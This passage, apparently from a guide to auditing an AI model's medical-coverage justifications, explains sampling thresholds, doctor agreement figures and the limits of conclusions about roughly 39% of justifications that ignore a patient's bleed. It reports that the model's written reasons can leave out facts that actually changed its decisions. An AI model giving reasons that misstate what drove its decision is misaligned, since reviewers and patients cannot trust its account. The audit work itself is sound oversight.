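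The audit report should also give the thresholds and the date the evaluator set them. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would move some texts between groups. This shouldn't change the 39% figure much, because the doctors read a random share of every group, but it would change the number of flags. That is a good reason not to use the number of flags as the headline result.

The doctors will sometimes disagree with each other. Suppose that, before discussing the 50 texts, both thought 16 didn't use the bleed, both thought 27 did, and they split on seven. They agreed on 86% overall, but Anglin recommends separate figures for the two kinds of judgment:

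agreement on failures = 2 × 16 ÷ (2 × 16 + 7) = 82%

agreement on passes = 2 × 27 ÷ (2 × 27 + 7) = 89%

They settle the seven by discussion and count three as failures, which brings the total to 19 failures. If they couldn't settle a case, the evaluator could report it separately, as OIG did with payments it considered only potentially improper. The agreement figures apply only to these 50 texts, which include unusually many hard ones. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* describes agreement on a sample chosen this way as "only descriptive".

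### Claims that go too far

The audit supports the claim that roughly four in ten of this model's justifications last year for patients who had bled did not use the bleed in their argument. Several broader claims would need other evidence.

One possibility is that the model ignored the bleed when it made those decisions. In one edited case the decision changed while the reasons stayed the same, so the model can evidently use a fact without writing about it. The 20 cases in which both changed are good evidence that the decision depended on the edited fact, but they don't prove that the written reasons produced the decision.

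The audit also doesn't show that the other six in ten decisions were right. A justification can use a detail of the case, such as the bleed, and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. To check the decisions, doctors would have to decide the original cases themselves and compare their answers with the model's.

The evaluator also can't clear an individual patient's justification without reading it. In the group with varied wording and a good fit, the doctors read 16 texts and found one that didn't use the bleed. The 32 they didn't read probably include about two more, but the evaluator can't tell which.

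The estimate also applies only to the 12,000 decisions in the sampling frame. If the insurer switches to a new model in January, or starts using the old one for cancer drugs, the evaluator will need a new sample. With a new model, the evaluator could reuse the lists of required particulars for these patients and the doctors' own justifications, so the second audit would take much less work than the first.
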